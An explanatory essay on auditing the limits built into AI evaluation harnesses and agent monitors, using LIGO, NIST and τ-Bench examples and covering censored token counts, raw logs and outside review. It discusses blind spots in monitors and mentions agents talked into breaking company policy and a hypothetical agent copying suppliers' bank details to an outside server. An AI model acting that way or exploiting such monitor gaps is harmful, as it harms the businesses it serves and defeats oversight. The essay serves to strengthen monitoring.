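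In AI evaluations, testing a tighter token budget takes much less compute than testing a looser one, because McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of the full budget with half of it needs no new runs. But that comparison can miss a smaller limit within the overall one. An example in UK AISI's guide to limits gives each run 15 minutes but stops any single command after three minutes. An agent that needs a five-minute command to crack a password would fail even if the whole run were allowed more time.

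A data filter can greatly change how a result is found. In August 2017, for example, LIGO recorded the first gravitational waves observed from two colliding neutron stars. *GW170817* (2017) explains that the automatic search registered the event only at the Hanford, Washington, observatory because a signal at the Livingston detector had reached its electronic maximum. The event was visible in a plot of the data from both detectors.

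*Realtime search for compact binary mergers* (2020) reran a search program on the event with two configurations. In the first, the program removed the burst of noise at Livingston, but quality flags still blocked the surrounding data, so it reported the event at Hanford alone. In the second, it matched the event across both LIGO detectors. Both results were strong enough for a public alert, so in this case the filter changed which detectors were included in the report but not whether the event qualified for an alert.

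Removing faulty test items is another way to recompute a result. Kirgis and colleagues searched 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-Bench (TauBench) for tasks that almost no model passed and tasks that better models failed more often than weaker ones. They found errors or ambiguities in 25. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model would pass five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Still, the models' true ability could be lower than 40%, because some of the faulty tasks might have been hard even without the errors.

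### 5. Keep raw values and report "at least"

Keeping raw values, as NASA did with its light measurements, needn't take much space, because the tool only needs a second copy of the values that a bound changes. If a bound changes 0.1% of ten million values, the tool stores 10,000 extra numbers. Raw records of an agent's actions take more space, so people are tempted to discard them. Inspect can leave images out of its logs, but UK AISI warns that they can't be recovered later. For an agent that operates a computer, screenshots may be the only record of what it saw.

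The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. Without those details, the logs may be impossible to interpret later.

Some values have no raw version, such as the number of tokens an agent would have needed if the harness hadn't stopped it. These values are censored, like the refund recorded as "more than 10", and the same kind of fit works for any number of them. Let *dᵢ* be 1 if the value *xᵢ* is exact and 0 if the true value is known only to lie above *xᵢ*. The likelihood is

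*L* = ∏ *f*(*xᵢ*)^*dᵢ* × *S*(*xᵢ*)^(1 − *dᵢ*).

As in the refund example, each exact value contributes its density *f*(*x*), and each censored value contributes the probability of a larger value, given by the survival function *S*(*x*) = 1 − *F*(*x*). The best fit maximizes *L*.

Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, works this out for the exponential distribution, where *f*(*x*) = λe^(−λ*x*) and *S*(*x*) = e^(−λ*x*). With *D* exact values and a total of *T* over all values, exact and censored,

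log *L* = *D* log λ − λ*T*.

The slope of this expression, *D*/λ − *T*, is zero when λ = *D*/*T*, so the estimated mean is *T*/*D*. Its standard error is about the estimate divided by √*D*.

NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example* has data from 20 devices. Ten failed after 54 to 386 hours, and the other ten were still working when the test ended at 500 hours. The ten failure times total 2,771 hours, so the total running time for all 20 devices, *T*, is 2,771 + 10 × 500 = 7,771 hours. NIST fits a Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change with age. The estimated mean lifetime varies greatly depending on how the analysis treats the ten devices that were still working.

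| Treatment of the ten survivors | Mean life |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 277 hours |
| Count them as failures at 500 hours | 389 hours |
| Treat them as censored, with a Weibull distribution | 541 hours |
| Treat them as censored, with an exponential distribution | 777 hours |

The last two figures are far apart, and there is little reason in the data to prefer either. The Weibull has an AIC of 154.3 and the exponential 155.1, where AIC is a score for comparing fits and lower is better. The exponential estimate also has a standard error of about 246 hours. It is therefore safest to report that the mean is at least 389 hours, since this requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. An analyst can add the fitted estimates, each labeled with its distribution.

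The same arithmetic applies to AI agents if we count tokens instead of hours, with two complications. Rodríguez notes that the method assumes we learn nothing from a censored value except that the true value exceeds the cutoff. This holds if every run has the same token limit, but not if an operator stops runs that look stuck. Those runs would probably have needed more tokens than the others, so the estimate comes out too low. Some agents would also never finish, however many tokens they had, in which case the mean number of tokens needed to finish doesn't exist.

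On a dashboard, all this can come down to a few words, such as "at least $10,000 (three losses reached the limit)".

### 6. Ask someone outside the team what the tool can't show

People who build a tool tend to test it for the outcomes they already had in mind. Someone from outside the team should write down about ten bad outcomes before seeing the dashboard, and the team then has to point to where each one would appear. This exercise is a proposal, but bank regulators' idea of "effective challenge" supports using an independent reviewer with the authority to get changes made.

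An outsider looking at the invoice monitor might ask what happens if the agent pays the right amount to the wrong supplier. The monitor would record a loss of zero until the real supplier complained, perhaps a month later. The monitor needs a new field for the recipient, because loosening the bounds wouldn't help.

Kirgis and colleagues found a gap of this kind in τ-Bench, whose overall score doesn't show how easily customers can talk an agent into breaking company policy. On 13 tasks where a simulated customer pushed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo granted one about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their overall scores were roughly equal. They also argue that companies using an agent know best which failures matter, so these companies are a good source of outsiders.

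### 7. Decide in advance what reopens a bound

Each entry in the register should list the events that trigger another review. These include a new model, a new permission for the agent, values reaching the bound more often, and an outside warning, such as CME's notices about negative oil prices.

A software update belongs on the list even if every setting stays the same. Version 0.3.287 of Inspect, from 31 October 2026, changed what happens when certain outside agent programs connected to Inspect reach an agent limit. According to UK AISI, the limit now ends that agent instead of the whole run. The number in the register would stay the same after the update, but its effect on the results could change. Sending the ten records through again after each update would catch many such changes.

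Auditors should also recheck a tool's limits when its results disagree with someone else's. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's own scores and investigating large differences. This works best for low scores on ordinary benchmarks, because on tests of dangerous abilities the developer's score may be too low for the same reason as the evaluator's.

For each event, the register should list the steps to take until the review is finished. Interactive Brokers knew its price range was out of date but kept accepting new positions. The invoice agent's owner could require human approval for payments above $10,000 while the team checks the bounds.

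### What an audit costs

An audit takes staff time that small teams may not have. Kirgis and colleagues think that evaluators often skip log analysis because it is expensive to do well and nobody holds them accountable for skipping it. The International Network calls it an open question which of its recommendations a team with few resources should follow first. Planting ten records is a good place to start because it shows which bounds cause problems before anyone has documented all of them.

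Auditing a tool before the full evaluation can save money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one of the agents supplied with τ-Bench had been shown test questions as examples. The researchers discovered this only after they had finished evaluating that agent, and had to discard the results. A few small runs and an hour reading the logs could have caught the problem before they paid for the full evaluation.

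Automated searches raise false alarms. Maaz and colleagues' agent wrote 984 bug reports at a cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers checked 50 reports. They judged 56% valid, at a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, and 32% both valid and worth reporting, at about $17 each. The real cost is higher, because these figures leave out the reviewers' time and the 50 reports came from the top-scoring 80%. The reviewers also often disagreed before discussing the cases. In one case, the agent reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar. People who search for hidden limits will have the same trouble telling mistakes from deliberate choices.

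Keeping extreme values also means keeping more bad data. Suppose currency bugs produce 50 false losses a month, averaging $2 million each. If the invoice monitor accepted them, it would report $100 million a month in losses that never happened. Quarantining them and reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 12.5 hours a month. LIGO's analysts accepted a similar burden when they kept their list of events from excluded periods, when noise produces more false signals.

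Repeated audits can gradually make the bounds useless. When a limit hides a real extreme, someone has a reason to loosen it, but nobody notices when it stops a fault, so after a few years the input check may accept anything. To prevent this, the auditor can keep a second set of ten records that contains only faults, such as a loss of $40 billion or a session that ends before it starts. Whenever someone moves a bound, the team can run both sets through the pipeline and compare the results before deciding whether to keep the change. A change that saves two more true extremes but lets in six more faults may not be an improvement.

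### Outcomes that no test or field covers

All ten records in the invoice audit had an amount in dollars. If the agent copied suppliers' bank details to an outside server, the monitor would have no field for recording this. It would miss the leak whatever its bounds were, and planted losses would not reveal the gap. The outsider in step 6 might think of it, but only if somebody has imagined that kind of failure.

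In LIGO's blind test, the organizers planted a burst that lasted about 12 milliseconds, along with a fake signal from two spiralling objects. The search for spiralling objects did not identify the burst as significant because it wasn't designed for bursts. LIGO and Virgo had a separate search for bursts that made fewer assumptions about a signal's shape, so widening the first search's thresholds would have been the wrong remedy.

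AI developers can do something similar by reviewing a random sample of sessions without a checklist. Dubois and colleagues also suggest giving a judge model an "other" category with room for an explanation, which can reveal patterns nobody had listed. Both methods depend on the event leaving a trace in the logs. If an agent does harm through a system that nobody records, even a complete register of bounds won't show it.
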